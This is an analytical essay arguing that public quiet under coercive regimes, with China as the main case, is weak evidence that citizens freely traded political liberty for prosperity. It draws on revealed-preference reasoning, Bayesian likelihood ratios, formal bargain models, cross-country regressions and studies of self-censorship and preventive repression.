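# Why acquiescence under coercion does not show a free trade of liberty for prosperity

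## The inference from quiet to consent

Some authoritarian governments have delivered decades of economic growth while meeting little open resistance. Commentators often infer from this quiet that people chose to give up political liberty in exchange for prosperity. Critics reply that policing, censorship and the difficulty of organising would have kept people just as quiet even if they had hated the arrangement. The dispute matters beyond any one country because people cite this quiet as evidence of what human beings in general will give up for a comfortable life.

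Acquiescence means living under a government without openly resisting it, whatever the reason. The word describes only conduct, so it applies to a devoted party member as well as to a dissident who has stopped speaking out.

The supposed trade is also called the authoritarian bargain, which *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef, 2009) defines as an unspoken arrangement in which citizens give up political influence and the ruling elite spends public money on them. In Mexico, the long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party gave benefits to organised labour, and labour groups backed its limits on political freedom. South Korea's rulers came to terms with big investors and conglomerates. Governments in the oil-rich Middle East paid for welfare out of oil earnings. The Mexican unions and the Korean conglomerates could negotiate through their leaders and withhold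 their support, so "bargain" is a fair word for what they did. The word fits less well for an arrangement between a government and a whole population that has nobody to negotiate for it.

A related idea is performance legitimacy, which means accepting a government's right to rule because of the results it delivers. In The China Project's *The CCP's search for legitimacy in legality*, an interview with the legal scholar Taisu Zhang, those results are social stability and especially growth. This kind of legitimacy doesn't require a bargain, since a citizen may think that a government has earned its right to rule without having traded anything away. A citizen may also go along with a trade while thinking that the government has no right to rule.

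In a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Zhang wrote that after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the Chinese government and the population struck an implicit bargain: people would accept authoritarian rule in return for higher living standards. Zhang conceded that it may not have been a true bargain, since the word implies that people had actual freedom of choice. Other writers omit this qualification. *China’s new social contract* (Oman Observer, 2024) describes "a straightforward bargain" of growth for curbs on liberty, and *Xi Jinping’s Chinese Dream Has Replaced the Maoist Credo* (Jacobin, 2026) describes a pragmatic contract of social stability in return for continued growth.

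Feigenbaum (2017), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the same history as a permission granted by China's rulers, who let people grow rich so long as they accepted the Party's authority and gave up organised challenges to it. This is a rule with a reward for obeying it, and people can obey a rule without having agreed to it. The terms also change. According to the essay in the Oman Observer, as growth slowed, Xi Jinping sought to shift the basis of the government's legitimacy from growth to security, with promises about the environment and "common prosperity". An arrangement is at best metaphorically a contract if one party can rewrite what it owes and the other has no recognised way to object.

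### The steps and what they assume

Talk of a bargain relies on the economic idea of revealed preference, which means inferring what people prefer from what they chose among the options they had. A shopper's choice of tea is evidence that they prefer it to coffee if both were available at the same price, but not if the shop stocked only tea. The inference therefore depends on the choice set, meaning the options a person could actually have taken and what they would have had to give up or endure to take each one.

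Written out in full, the reasoning from quiet to values goes like this:

1. The people of this country do not resist their government.
2. People who do not resist a government accept its rule.
3. People who accept its rule have chosen it over an alternative.
4. The alternative was a life with more liberty and less prosperity.
5. People prefer what they choose to what they turn down.
6. So these people value prosperity above liberty.

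We observe only that people are quiet. To conclude that they freely traded liberty for prosperity, one has to assume that they had a real alternative, that they could refuse without punishment, that they knew enough to compare the options, that their choice affected the outcome, and that the ruler had not created their wants.

Whether quiet shows consent depends on what alternatives people have. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), a yearly rating of political rights, gives China 0 out of 4 for the opposition's chance of gaining support or power through elections. In Desai and colleagues' formal model, the citizen's only alternative to accepting the bargain is an uprising. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2022) uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show why alternatives matter: a person may starve because they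 are poor or because they have decided to fast. The outcome is the same, but only the person who fasts has chosen hunger over food.

Even a free choice would support a weaker conclusion than the one the argument draws. Someone who chooses a doubled income with a censored press over poverty with a free press has shown only that they prefer the first combination to the second. They might still refuse to give up a free press for a 5% raise, and they might choose both liberty and prosperity if they could.

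Punishment changes what people are choosing between. Freedom House reports that Chinese citizens who tried to found independent parties or democracy movements are nearly all in prison, under house arrest or in exile. A person who sees this and stays quiet has shown that they prefer silence to prison, which is different from preferring money to liberty.

People may also acquiesce because they expect refusal to achieve nothing. Przeworski, who lived in communist Poland, says that most people there opposed the regime, but no one believed it could fall, because the Soviet Army would not allow it. The number of opponents began to matter only when it became clear that the Soviets could not or would not intervene. The simpler explanation for why the quiet ended is that Poles' options had changed. An observer who had read the quiet as acceptance would instead have to conclude that Poles had suddenly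 changed their minds about communism.

*Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) reviews research on censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression, and treats them as parts of one system of control. Their long-term effects on public opinion remain unsettled (Talgatova, 2026), but the inference from quiet to consent faces a problem even if that question stays open. Przeworski observes that autocrats tell their people democracy is disorderly, and that most people believe what their rulers tell them. Citizens who reject democracy for that reason are trying to avoid disorder, so their choice does not show that they freely traded liberty for prosperity.

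The condition about wants is the hardest to test. If a government has run the schools and newspapers for a person's whole life, the fact that they want what it provides is poor evidence of what they would have wanted otherwise. Przeworski asks whether Mr Smith from Iowa would support the Chinese Communist Party if he lived in Guangdong, and whether Ms Zhou from Guangdong would be an ardent democrat in Iowa, and sees no way to answer. Because of this uncertainty, critics of autocracy cannot assume that people free of propaganda would have chosen liberty. Przeworski also points out that democracies shape their citizens' preferences.

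When one of these conditions fails, the conclusion may still be true. People who live under threat of arrest may value prosperity above liberty, but their silence does not show that they do.

### How much quiet can count for

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only as far as it is likelier under the one than under the other. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, uses it as a multiplier:

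odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

An invented example shows how much the conditions above matter. Suppose that, as far as anyone knows, a citizen is equally likely to be content with the government or opposed to it. Contented people stay quiet with probability 0.98, and opponents, who fear arrest, stay quiet with probability 0.95. If the citizen stays quiet, an observer learns almost nothing. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, so the probability that the citizen is content rises from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95), or about 51%.

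Now suppose that protest is safe, so that opponents stay quiet with probability only 0.40. The likelihood ratio becomes 2.45, and the same silence raises the probability of contentment to about 71%. The citizen did the same thing in both cases, and silence is stronger evidence of contentment here only because an opponent would have been more likely to protest.

The 51% figure assumes an observer who began at 50%. Someone who began 80% confident that the citizen was content ends at 80.5%, and a sceptic who began at 20% ends at 20.5%. Under heavy repression, quiet barely changes either estimate, so neither the believer nor the sceptic can cite it as support.

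The silence of many people may be no better evidence of contentment than the silence of one. If contented people stay quiet with probability 0.98 and opponents with probability 0.95, each person's silence favours the hypothesis that everybody is content over the hypothesis that everybody is opposed by a ratio of about 1.03. Multiplying the ratios for 100 quiet people gives odds of about 22 to 1 in favour of contentment. But that multiplication is valid only if people fall silent independently of one another and both probabilities are exact. The same police and censors act on everyone, and people watch what their neighbours do. An outside observer also doesn't know how often opponents of a particular government stay quiet. If the true probability is 0.98 rather than 0.95, the ratio is exactly 1, and even the silence of a billion people is not evidence for either hypothesis.

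Przeworski quotes a passage from *The Structure of Freedom* (1958) in which the political theorist Christian Bay imagines a regime that manufactures its support through a monopoly over the mass media and backs it with severe coercion of opponents. Bay concludes that "no amount of public support" for such a regime can prove that the ruling few are not exploiting the people's genuine interests. This applies to cheering crowds as well as to silence. It also concerns both what people want and their interests, which they can misjudge.

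Przeworski compares Bay with Hanna Pitkin, a theorist of representation who held that a government cannot represent people whom it manipulates or coerces. Pitkin's claim is normative, about what should count as representation, while Przeworski reads Bay's claim as epistemic, about what an observer can know. In his example, an observer who sees Paris on fire can conclude that the public rejects the government's claim to represent it, but an observer who sees calm in Beijing can't conclude anything either way.

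The invented numbers have the same lopsidedness. Under heavy repression, the citizen's silence changed the estimated probability of opposition by only one percentage point. A protest would have raised it from 50% to about 71%, because opponents protest with probability 0.05 and contented people with probability 0.02. Rulers face this problem too. Desai and colleagues describe the "dictator's dilemma", in which repression leads citizens to feign support even while they conspire to rebel, so the ruler cannot trust displays of support.

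Przeworski goes slightly too far in calling the absence of protest "uninformative" when people cannot object. That is true only where opponents are as likely to stay quiet as contented people, and few places are that closed. In November 2022, as Zhang recounts in Foreign Affairs, massive protests forced the Chinese government to abandon its "zero COVID" policy. Chinese citizens can evidently protest against a particular policy if the grievance is severe enough, so their silence about another policy is probably weak evidence that they accept it. Their silence about one-party rule is much weaker evidence, because organising against it lands people in prison.

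### Weak evidence and real support

Quiet is therefore weak evidence that people are content where opposition is dangerous or futile. An opinion article in Taiwan News applies the same reasoning to China, where the absence of public debate about the Party's record does not demonstrate a national consensus. Some critics go further and make the false claim that nobody really supports an autocracy and that people are quiet only out of fear. That does not follow from quiet being weak evidence of contentment.

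Przeworski now accepts that some autocracies must have enjoyed widespread support for at least part of their history. He has therefore withdrawn a line he wrote with Jennifer Gandhi in 2006, that "dictators are dictators because they cannot win elections". Average Chinese incomes have increased sixfold since 1978, and poor peasants from Chongqing who now live in well-kept city apartments do not need propaganda to know that they are better off. Many Russians value the order that they credit Vladimir Putin with restoring. Przeworski adds that masses of people supported the repression itself during Stalin's purges in the 1930s, the Cultural Revolution in China and the antisemitic campaign in Poland in 1968. Many people under any government do not think much about politics.

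Defenders of such governments make the opposite mistake, taking conduct as a sign of contentment when an opponent would act the same way. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, reported with approval how the former Singaporean diplomat Kishore Mahbubani answered a journalist who had attributed China's success to "high-level repression". Mahbubani replied that a party that relied only on repression would not have created the world's most dynamic economy. This fairly answers the view that repression explains everything. He added that 129 million Chinese people left the country freely in 2019 and all came back. But a traveller who dislikes the government also has a job, a home and parents to return to, so returning is weak evidence of contentment for much the same reason that public quiet is.

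Even when surveys or other methods reveal real support, that support need not be a trade of liberty for prosperity. The Economist's *Does a crummy economy threaten China's social contract?* (2026) describes the Communist Party's quest for legitimacy as being about much more than growth. A citizen who backs the Party out of national pride or fear of disorder supports it sincerely, but has not traded any liberty for a higher income.

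## What the citizen chooses between in the bargain model

Anyone who says that people traded liberty for prosperity is claiming that they compared two options and chose the one they preferred, and so has to name the option they rejected. Desai and colleagues model this choice as a game between an authoritarian ruler and a representative citizen, who stands for the whole population. In their game, the option the citizen rejects is a revolt.

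The ruler controls rents, meaning income that comes with holding power, such as the profits of a state oil company. The ruler decides how much of this income to hand over to citizens and which policy to adopt. Call the total rents R, the part transferred to citizens S, the policy x and the number of citizens N. Then:

ruler's utility = u(R − S) + v(x)

citizen's utility = u(S/N) + v(x)

Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. The ruler and the citizen each have their own functions u, which gives the utility of money, and v, which gives the utility of policy. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and v equals 1 at the policy the person likes best.

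The citizen can accept the ruler's offer or try to overthrow the ruler. An uprising succeeds with probability p, and the citizens then take all the rents and set the policy they prefer. If it fails, the ruler pays them nothing and imposes the ruler's own favourite policy. A ruler who wants to avoid an uprising must therefore satisfy the participation constraint, the condition that accepting must be at least as good for the citizen as refusing:

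u(S/N) + v(x) ≥ p × [u(R/N) + 1] + (1 − p) × v(ruler's favourite policy)

The citizen compares the value of the ruler's offer with the average value of a revolt, weighting success and failure by their probabilities. The ruler offers no more than necessary, so the two values end up equal and the citizen does no better by accepting than by revolting. The citizen will therefore accept a terrible offer if the average value of a revolt is just as low.

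Policy is only a rough proxy for liberty in this model. Desai and colleagues treat political liberalisation as bringing policy closer to what citizens want. A dictator who shared the citizens' tastes would give them everything that v measures without letting anyone vote. The equation leaves out the value some people place on free speech for its own sake.

### Three predictions

The first hypothesis is that a ruler with more rents pays citizens more. Citizens have more to gain from a revolt, so they require a better offer. The ruler also becomes more inclined to improve the offer with money rather than political rights, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich ruler. Political rights rise if the citizens' higher demands have the larger effect, and fall if the shift toward money does.

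Under the second hypothesis, transfers fall as the population grows, because the spoils of a revolt are split among more people and each dollar of transfers buys less goodwill. The effect on rights is again ambiguous. Citizens can demand less overall, but policy concessions, unlike cash, don't have to be divided among them.

The third hypothesis is that a higher chance of a successful uprising raises both transfers and rights. It matters most for inferring what citizens value from their acquiescence, because it means that how much the ruler must offer them to acquiesce depends on how strong the ruler is.

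### The same citizen at two prices

To illustrate how large this dependence can be, suppose that receiving all the rents is worth 1 to the citizen, the citizen's preferred policy is also worth 1, and the ruler's policy is worth 0. Suppose also that the utility of money is the square root of the share of the rents the citizen receives. A revolt that succeeds with probability p is then worth 2p on average, because success brings all the rents and the preferred policy, while failure brings neither.

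Suppose the ruler concedes nothing on policy. If p is 0.4, a revolt is worth 0.8, and the citizen accepts any share whose square root is at least 0.8, which means a share of at least 64%. If p is 0.05, a revolt is worth 0.1, and the citizen accepts a share as small as 1%. The citizen's values are identical in both cases, but an observer who used the smallest acceptable share to measure how much the citizen cares about liberty would conclude that the second citizen hardly cares.

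The ruler can also replace some of the money with a policy concession. With p at 0.4, a concession worth 0.3 to the citizen leaves 0.5 to make up in money, which takes 25% of the rents instead of 64%. Money and political influence are substitutes in the model in this sense. Desai and colleagues assumed this when they added the two terms together. They did not ask citizens how much money would make up for a lost right, or estimate the amount from citizens' behavior.

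The reasoning also fails in the other direction, because citizens with very different values can accept the same price. Suppose that three citizens value their preferred policy at 0, 1 and 3, where all the rents are still worth 1. Each faces a different chance of success:

| Value of preferred policy | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Smallest share of rents accepted | Free choice between all the rents and the preferred policy |
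|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | Takes the rents |
| 1 | 10% | 4% | Is indifferent |
| 3 | 5% | 4% | Takes the policy |

All three citizens in the table settle for 4% of the rents and no political influence. The one who cares nothing for liberty and the one who values it three times as highly as all the money in the treasury differ only in the last column, which shows a choice that nobody in the model faces. Accepting the offer brings a little money and no influence. A successful revolt brings both wealth and the preferred policy, and a failed one brings neither. No outcome gives the citizen liberty but less prosperity, so the citizen's decisions cannot show which of the two they would give up for the other.

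Przeworski doubts that expected utility, the average used here, captures how such people feel. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, he notes that it assigns the same value to someone who hates the regime but sees almost no chance of change and to someone who cares less but sees a good chance. He finds it implausible that the two would value their situations equally, since the first is likely to feel impotent, despondent and perhaps angry. If he is right, the equation leaves out a further difference between people who accept the same terms.

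Desai and colleagues assume that the ruler's capacity for repression affects p, but they do not let the ruler choose how much to repress. In *A Model of Political Uprisings*, Soto and Makdisi (2023) add this choice by letting the ruler spend part of the rents on repression. This spending raises the penalty for revolting, which citizens bear whether or not they win. Soto and Makdisi subtract the penalty from consumption, but subtracting it from utility instead keeps the arithmetic simple. With p at 0.4, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the value of a revolt from 0.8 to 0.3, and the smallest acceptable share falls from 64% to 9%. At a penalty of 0.8, the citizen will accept a share of zero. The ruler can then satisfy the participation constraint without giving the citizen anything, which makes it strange to call the result a bargain.

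Their citizens also do not know how large the rents are, so they have to guess the total from public information and what they receive. They support the ruler if their share seems good. Soto and Makdisi conclude that support costs the ruler less when citizens find the total hard to estimate. A citizen may then accept a share that would seem insulting if the accounts were public.

Both models treat the population as one person who decides whether to rise up. Soto and Makdisi defend this by assuming that all citizens have the same preferences and that no individual bears a separate burden for taking part. Real people do bear one, which gives them a reason to stay at home even when most of them want the ruler gone. So although the representative citizen's acceptance at least reflects a judgement that revolt is not worth it for the population as a whole, the absence of revolt in a real country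 does not show even that.

### What the cross-country data can test

Desai and colleagues tested their predictions on 828 yearly observations of 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999. They counted partial democracies with contested elections as non-democratic. One equation predicted welfare spending per person, including spending on health, education and pensions. The other predicted political rights, measured by Polity, an index of democracy and autocracy that runs from −10 to 10. They estimated the two equations together by seemingly unrelated regression, which allows unmeasured events to affect both outcomes at once.

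They could not observe rents or the chance of an uprising directly, so they used stand-ins. Government revenue from sources other than tax stood for rents, and the labour force as a share of the population stood for the size of the group. Military spending stood for the capacity to repress. For threats to the ruler they used a "state failure" score based on revolutions, ethnic wars and similar crises. These are the main coefficients, all statistically significant at the 1% level:

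| Factor | Welfare spending | Political rights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-tax revenue | 0.206 | −0.013 |
| Labour force share | −0.474 | 0.239 |
| Income per person | 0.766 | −0.063 |
| Military spending | 0.230 | −0.032 |
| State failure score | −0.061 | 0.021 |

The first two rows fit the model. Governments with more non-tax revenue spend more on welfare and allow fewer rights, and those in countries with a larger labour force do the reverse. The effect on rights is small, though. By these coefficients, doubling non-tax revenue goes with about 15% more welfare spending but a fall of about 0.2 points on the Polity scale for a typical country in the sample. When Desai and colleagues compared each country with itself over time, by adding a separate constant for each country, the link between revenue and rights was no longer statistically significant.

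The third hypothesis had less support. Governments that faced more instability allowed more rights, as predicted, but they spent less on welfare, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge contradicts their expectation. Perhaps a government fighting a civil war has little money left for welfare. The result for military spending also fits the model poorly, although they do not present it as a failure. A stronger army should make a revolt less likely to succeed and so reduce what the ruler has to pay, yet countries with higher military spending also spent more on welfare. The cross-country figures therefore do not confirm that weaker citizens receive smaller transfers. They also do not support reading acquiescence as a fair deal, because that reading relies on the same model, in which citizens could refuse the offer.

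Desai and colleagues write in their introduction that the bargain "tends to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships", but their detailed results are less dramatic. They ran the same regressions on military regimes and on countries with the worst score on the Political Terror Scale, a five-point rating of human rights violations by the state. Several of the expected relationships lost statistical significance. In the most repressive group, for example, neither a larger labour force nor higher military spending had a clear effect on welfare, and more revenue no longer went with fewer rights. That group has only 100 observations, so some of the loss may reflect the small sample, and Desai and colleagues stress how regular the coefficients are when they discuss these results. At most, then, the evidence for a bargain is weakest in the most repressive regimes.

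Desai and colleagues report strong but preliminary support for the view that a common set of factors determines welfare spending and political rights together. Governments provide both, so a ruler who spends oil money on hospitals while banning opposition parties produces the predicted pattern whether citizens welcome the exchange, resent it or have never thought about it. When Desai and colleagues ran the regressions on democracies, the welfare equation looked similar, but they warned that it need not mean the same thing.

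They also acknowledge that their model omits conflict between groups of citizens, although rulers generally try to aim benefits at the groups whose support they need most. Nor does the ruler in the model choose how much to repress or how much risk of revolt to tolerate. In what they call the "pure" authoritarian bargain, the ruler provides public goods to avoid the need for repression. They accept that real dictatorships both provide public goods and repress, and they argue that this makes their test more likely to reject a true hypothesis than to confirm a false one. That argument supports their findings about budgets, but it doesn't justify inferring what citizens value, because repression could also explain why citizens accepted the bargain.

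Soto and Makdisi tested their version of the bargain model on about 125 developing countries between 1990 and 2019, looking at armed internal conflicts with more than 25 battle deaths a year. Countries with more military personnel, their proxy for repression, were less likely to be in conflict, as the model predicts, but the effect was small. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of military presence raised the probability of staying at peace by 0.5 percentage points, while the same move in income per person raised it by 7.9 points. Prosperity therefore appears to do far more than soldiers to prevent civil war. Soto and Makdisi explain the income effect by arguing that people with more to lose have less reason to fight. But people's unwillingness to risk their homes and jobs in a civil war doesn't show how much income they would give up for a free press.

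Better evidence that control can replace benefits comes from within China. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to win general goodwill by spending on public services. Digital surveillance helps the police find the committed opponents, so the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. In the bargain model, surveillance lowers p.

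The Chinese government introduced its Golden Shield surveillance system at different times in different places, so Xu could compare changes in counties with and without it. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above the county, had finished it by 2005, and some 280 finished later. A second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. Where the systems were complete, arrests of political activists and spending on public security went up, while welfare provision and other public goods went down.

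The comparison has weaknesses. Prefectures that finished early may have differed in other ways, and a county with a fixed budget that spends more on police has less for everything else. Xu's results held in models that account for earlier levels of repression. Nothing in the study suggests that people in the early counties had come to care less about liberty or public services. They received less because their government had become better at finding opponents, just as the citizen in the worked example accepted 1% instead of 64% although the citizen's values had not changed.

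### Benefits that people really value

One serious defence of performance legitimacy does not depend on the bargain model. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes*, Przeworski complains that many models of dictatorship ignore what rulers deliver. In these models, conditions are either good or bad, and the autocrat never tries to improve them. The autocrat does nothing when they are good, and when they are bad, censors the news, then explains it away and finally sends in the police. Real autocrats promote growth, fill potholes and invest in sports teams, and Przeworski doubts that everything they do is aimed at survival.

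His main example is again the rise in Chinese incomes, which for former peasants in Chongqing have doubled every five years. He finds it far-fetched to attribute support for the Communist Party to its manipulation of information.

Part of this complaint applies to Desai and colleagues. The ruler in their model provides benefits only by dividing a fixed sum, and only because citizens might otherwise revolt. But a government can also make the whole economy grow, and people may be grateful for that growth even if they have never considered a revolt. The participation constraint therefore poorly describes why they support such a government.

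In Democracy Paradox's podcast interview *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic* (2025), Przeworski returned to his imaginary Miss Zhou of Guangdong, who keeps out of politics, watches her income grow and has until recently seen her children do better than she did at their age. "Then she just gives up on anything else", he said, concluding that people who get important things they value are willing to give up democracy to some extent. He thought propaganda could reinforce good results but not replace them, and he knew of no case in which people believed it when the economy was in complete shambles. He also said that leaders who successfully weakened democracy, such as Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, often did so while the economy was growing fast.

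Economic growth surely wins governments real approval. Guriev and Treisman's *What makes governments popular?* examined approval ratings from 128 countries between 2005 and 2014 and found that good economic performance went with higher approval in both democracies and authoritarian states. But voters in a democracy who approve of their government because the economy is growing have not given up their vote in exchange for that growth. The same approval in an autocracy may therefore be ordinary satisfaction with a government that has done well.

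A trade also requires that the growth depended on giving up liberty. In the same Democracy Paradox interview, Przeworski described a book from 2000 in which he and several former students found that democracies and non-democracies grow at about the same rate on average. That average doesn't show how China would have grown under another government, but it does mean we can't assume that Miss Zhou would have been poorer with a vote. Without that assumption, her higher income doesn't count as something she got in exchange for liberty.

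People who value growth do not necessarily rank it above freedom, and may value freedom even more. Desai and colleagues cite cross-national survey research by MacCulloch and Pezzini (2002), who found that support for revolutionary action falls both when growth is faster and when politics becomes freer, and that freedom has the larger effect.

Przeworski's guess about Miss Zhou may still be right, and in a free election she might vote to keep the Party in power. But her contentment is evidence of how she rates the life she has, not of how much income she would give up for a vote or how much money she would want for surrendering one. Measuring that requires evidence from people who could have had either the money or the vote.

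## How repression removes the signs of opposition

Repression deters people from criticising the government. Many who would speak out if the penalty were mild keep quiet when they risk losing a job or going to prison. If everyone keeps quiet, the government has nobody to punish for dissent. An outsider who counts protests and arrests will then find few of either, as they would in a country where people are content.

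### Why rulers seldom carry out a threat that works

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a model of this choice. Each citizen has a level of dissent they would like to express, from 0 to 1, and a "boldness", meaning how much acting on that wish matters to them compared with avoiding punishment. The authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. Louder dissent is easier to notice:

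chance that the authority notices = v + (1 − v) × a

Here v is the level of surveillance and a is the amount of dissent expressed. Compared with staying silent, a citizen who dissents gains their boldness times a. If every offence carries the same punishment, their expected loss is the severity of that punishment times the chance that the authority notices.

Suppose the authority tolerates no dissent and v is 0.2. A citizen with boldness 2 wants to express dissent of 0.6. Speaking out is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to this citizen, and the authority notices with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. At a severity of 1, the expected punishment is 0.68, so the citizen speaks. Doubling the severity raises the expected punishment to 1.36, which is more than speaking out is worth, so the citizen keeps quiet.

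| Citizen | Severity | Dissent expressed | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants no dissent | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Wants dissent of 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 68% |
| Wants dissent of 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Doubling the severity of punishment cuts the number of punishments from 68 per 100 such citizens to none, so silenced opponents then have the same public record as contented citizens.

Daymude and colleagues prove that an authority can silence any population without punishing anyone if it tolerates no dissent, sees everything and threatens a harsh enough penalty. The proof assumes that people fully believe the threat, that they do not act together, and that the authority knows how bold they are. Because of this last assumption, Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that adjusts its policy by trial and error. In the run they describe, the authority first loosened its rules until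 it allowed all dissent, then tightened them. Punishments rose sharply while the boldest of its 100,000 citizens kept dissenting, then fell as they too gave in. A drop in arrests may therefore mean that a crackdown has succeeded.

When the simulated citizens were bold enough, the authority almost never found a policy that silenced them and ended up tolerating nearly everything. It punished few people in this case too, but citizens criticised it openly. Few arrests are therefore a sign of tolerance when people criticise the authority loudly, but if people are silent, they could be either content or completely deterred.

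Even mild public criticism can come from people who are deeply discontented. If the punishment grows with the offence, small offences carry little risk, so people with strong views moderate their dissent. With the same boldness and surveillance as before and a severity of 3, a citizen who wants to express 0.4 and one who wants to express 0.9 both express about 0.29. Daymude and colleagues give the example of "lying flat", a Chinese meme of 2021 that expressed weariness with the culture of overwork and stayed largely online, where the stakes were low.

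Daymude and colleagues cite research in which people behaved as the model predicts, though the model does not show how much of any country's silence is due to deterrence. After China's national legislature imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, Twitter users there deleted or restricted their accounts and took down old posts. Those posts are useful evidence because they record what people were willing to say when speaking was less risky. People can also be deterred without a dictatorship or a new threat of punishment. Traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell after the press revealed the extent of American online surveillance in June 2013.

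### Protests and arrests as selected evidence

Political scientists have long held that governments answer dissent with repression, and some call this the Law of Coercive Responsiveness. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, argue that the records used to test it have a selection problem. Rulers ban gatherings, infiltrate groups and arrest leaders before a protest can start, and citizens who expect a beating stay at home. Researchers can count only the protests that happen despite these measures and this fear, and the crackdowns on those protests. Both counts therefore understate the conflict between a government and its people. Those who do protest are also unusually determined, so they are a poor guide to the people who stayed at home.

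In March 2011, for example, Zimbabwe's authorities sent out riot police and arrested organisers after hearing that the opposition planned a march, according to press reports cited in *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025). The march never took place, so a list of protests would not include it.

To get round the selection problem, Ritter and Conrad used rainfall as an instrumental variable, because rain keeps some would-be protesters at home. They first predicted each day's dissent from the rainfall, then tested whether repression rose and fell with the predicted dissent. The method works only if rain affects repression solely through dissent, and not by changing how ready the government is to repress. Ritter and Conrad defend this assumption by pointing out that the leader who orders a crackdown is not out in the rain.

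Their main data cover 1,159 provinces in 54 African countries, day by day from 1990 to 2012. They added American states from 1974 to 1995. Much preventive repression is secret, so they used democracy as a stand-in, on the reasoning that a democratic government pays a higher political cost if the public catches it repressing people without clear cause. Ritter and Monroe (2024), in a correction to *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, fixed two errors in the data and reported these estimates:

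| Sample and method | Extra repressed events per extra dissent event | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Africa, ordinary regression | 0.233 | 0.003 |
| African non-democracies, using rain | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| African democracies, using rain | 0.271 | 0.067 |
| United States, using rain | 0.297 | 0.070 |

In democracies, governments repressed about one in four additional dissent events. In non-democracies the estimate is close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.11, so imprecise data alone do not explain the difference. Ritter and Conrad argue that protesters who have already defied preventive repression are hard to deter, and that governments respond to them sometimes with more force and sometimes with concessions.

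The study has weaknesses. Democracies differ from non-democracies in much besides preventive repression. The rain results also do not fit neatly with the argument for using rainfall data. In the American data and in African democracies, heavier rain goes with slightly more dissent once the equation accounts for the day's share of annual rainfall. The two rain measures overlap, so either one is hard to interpret alone. Still, the results are a good reason not to judge how much opposition an autocracy faces by the number of its crackdowns. The results do not show how many people would have protested if it had been safe.

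Andirin and colleagues try to measure how much protest governments prevent. They reason that a government set on preventing protests will block any it can foresee, so the protests that still occur will be hard to predict. They used commercial security alerts from 2010 to 2019 to check whether anyone had flagged protests in advance in each country and month. When higher export prices brought governments more money, prevention increased but violent suppression did not. If a country grows quieter when its oil revenue rises, the government may have bought goodwill with welfare spending, as the idea of an authoritarian bargain suggests, but it may also have used the money to prevent more protests.

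Outsiders mostly react to violence. In the same study, suppressing protests predicted the start of international sanctions, but preventing them did not. The United States imposed new sanctions after Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds in August 2018, but it had only expressed concern about the blocked march of 2011. Rulers therefore benefit from stopping protests early.

Rulers can also hide what they do, and some have moved from open violence toward managing information. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) compares two records from Brazil's military regime between 1964 and 1979: the yearly number of political killings, which the regime concealed and a truth commission later documented, and the share of submitted books that the regime openly censored. The two tended to move in opposite directions (correlation −0.45). The data cover only 16 years and the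 result is significant only at the 10% level, but it suggests that visible repression can fall while hidden repression rises.

Neither project can distinguish a deterred population from a contented one by its silence alone. A month without a protest flagged in advance counts as preventive in Andirin and colleagues' index, even if nobody wanted to protest. They acknowledge this link and show that the index also picks up known episodes of martial law in months when protests did occur. Titova and colleagues estimate that total repression in Russia stayed near its maximum from 2020 to 2025. But their formula starts at the maximum and subtracts an amount that depends on visible repression, so a country with no visible repression gets the highest possible score. The formula depends on their assumption that groups with grievances almost always exist and would organise if nothing deterred them. That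 is plausible for Russia, but their estimate can't be used as evidence of hidden opposition because they assumed it in advance.

### Fear in the moment and fear as habit

Experiments can separate fear from contentment more directly. For *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018), Lauren Young recruited 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe and randomly assigned them to either an exercise that induced mild fear or a neutral one. The frightened participants were less willing to dissent, both in hypothetical situations and in a measure of actual behaviour, and Young describes the reductions as large. They also became more averse to risk and more pessimistic about the factors that people weigh when deciding whether to dissent.

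All the participants supported the opposition and were randomly assigned to the exercises, so a greater liking for the government does not explain why the frightened group held back. In terms of the price model, fear made dissent seem more dangerous and made people less willing to take the risk. The experiment shows that fear can keep opponents quiet, but not how much of Zimbabwe's quiet came from fear. The mild fear induced in an exercise may also differ from the fear that comes from years of living with the police.

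Repression doesn't always deter dissent. LeBas's *Repression and dissent in moments of uncertainty* reports on a survey that followed the same Zimbabweans through the months around the 2018 election. Exposure to repression made people more inclined to dissent. LeBas describes the election as potentially pivotal, so perhaps the prospect of a change of government made the risk seem worth taking. Fear may therefore be least effective when a government could lose power.

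Surveillance also changes who stays visible. In *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, a study of Turkey, Serbia and Georgia, Çetinkaya and Lubrani (2026) found that protest has survived the spread of monitoring technology, but that people now hide their identities and gather in more scattered ways. Participation increasingly depends on how much risk people can tolerate and how much they have to lose from exposure. Crowds therefore don't reliably show who is discontented or how many people are.

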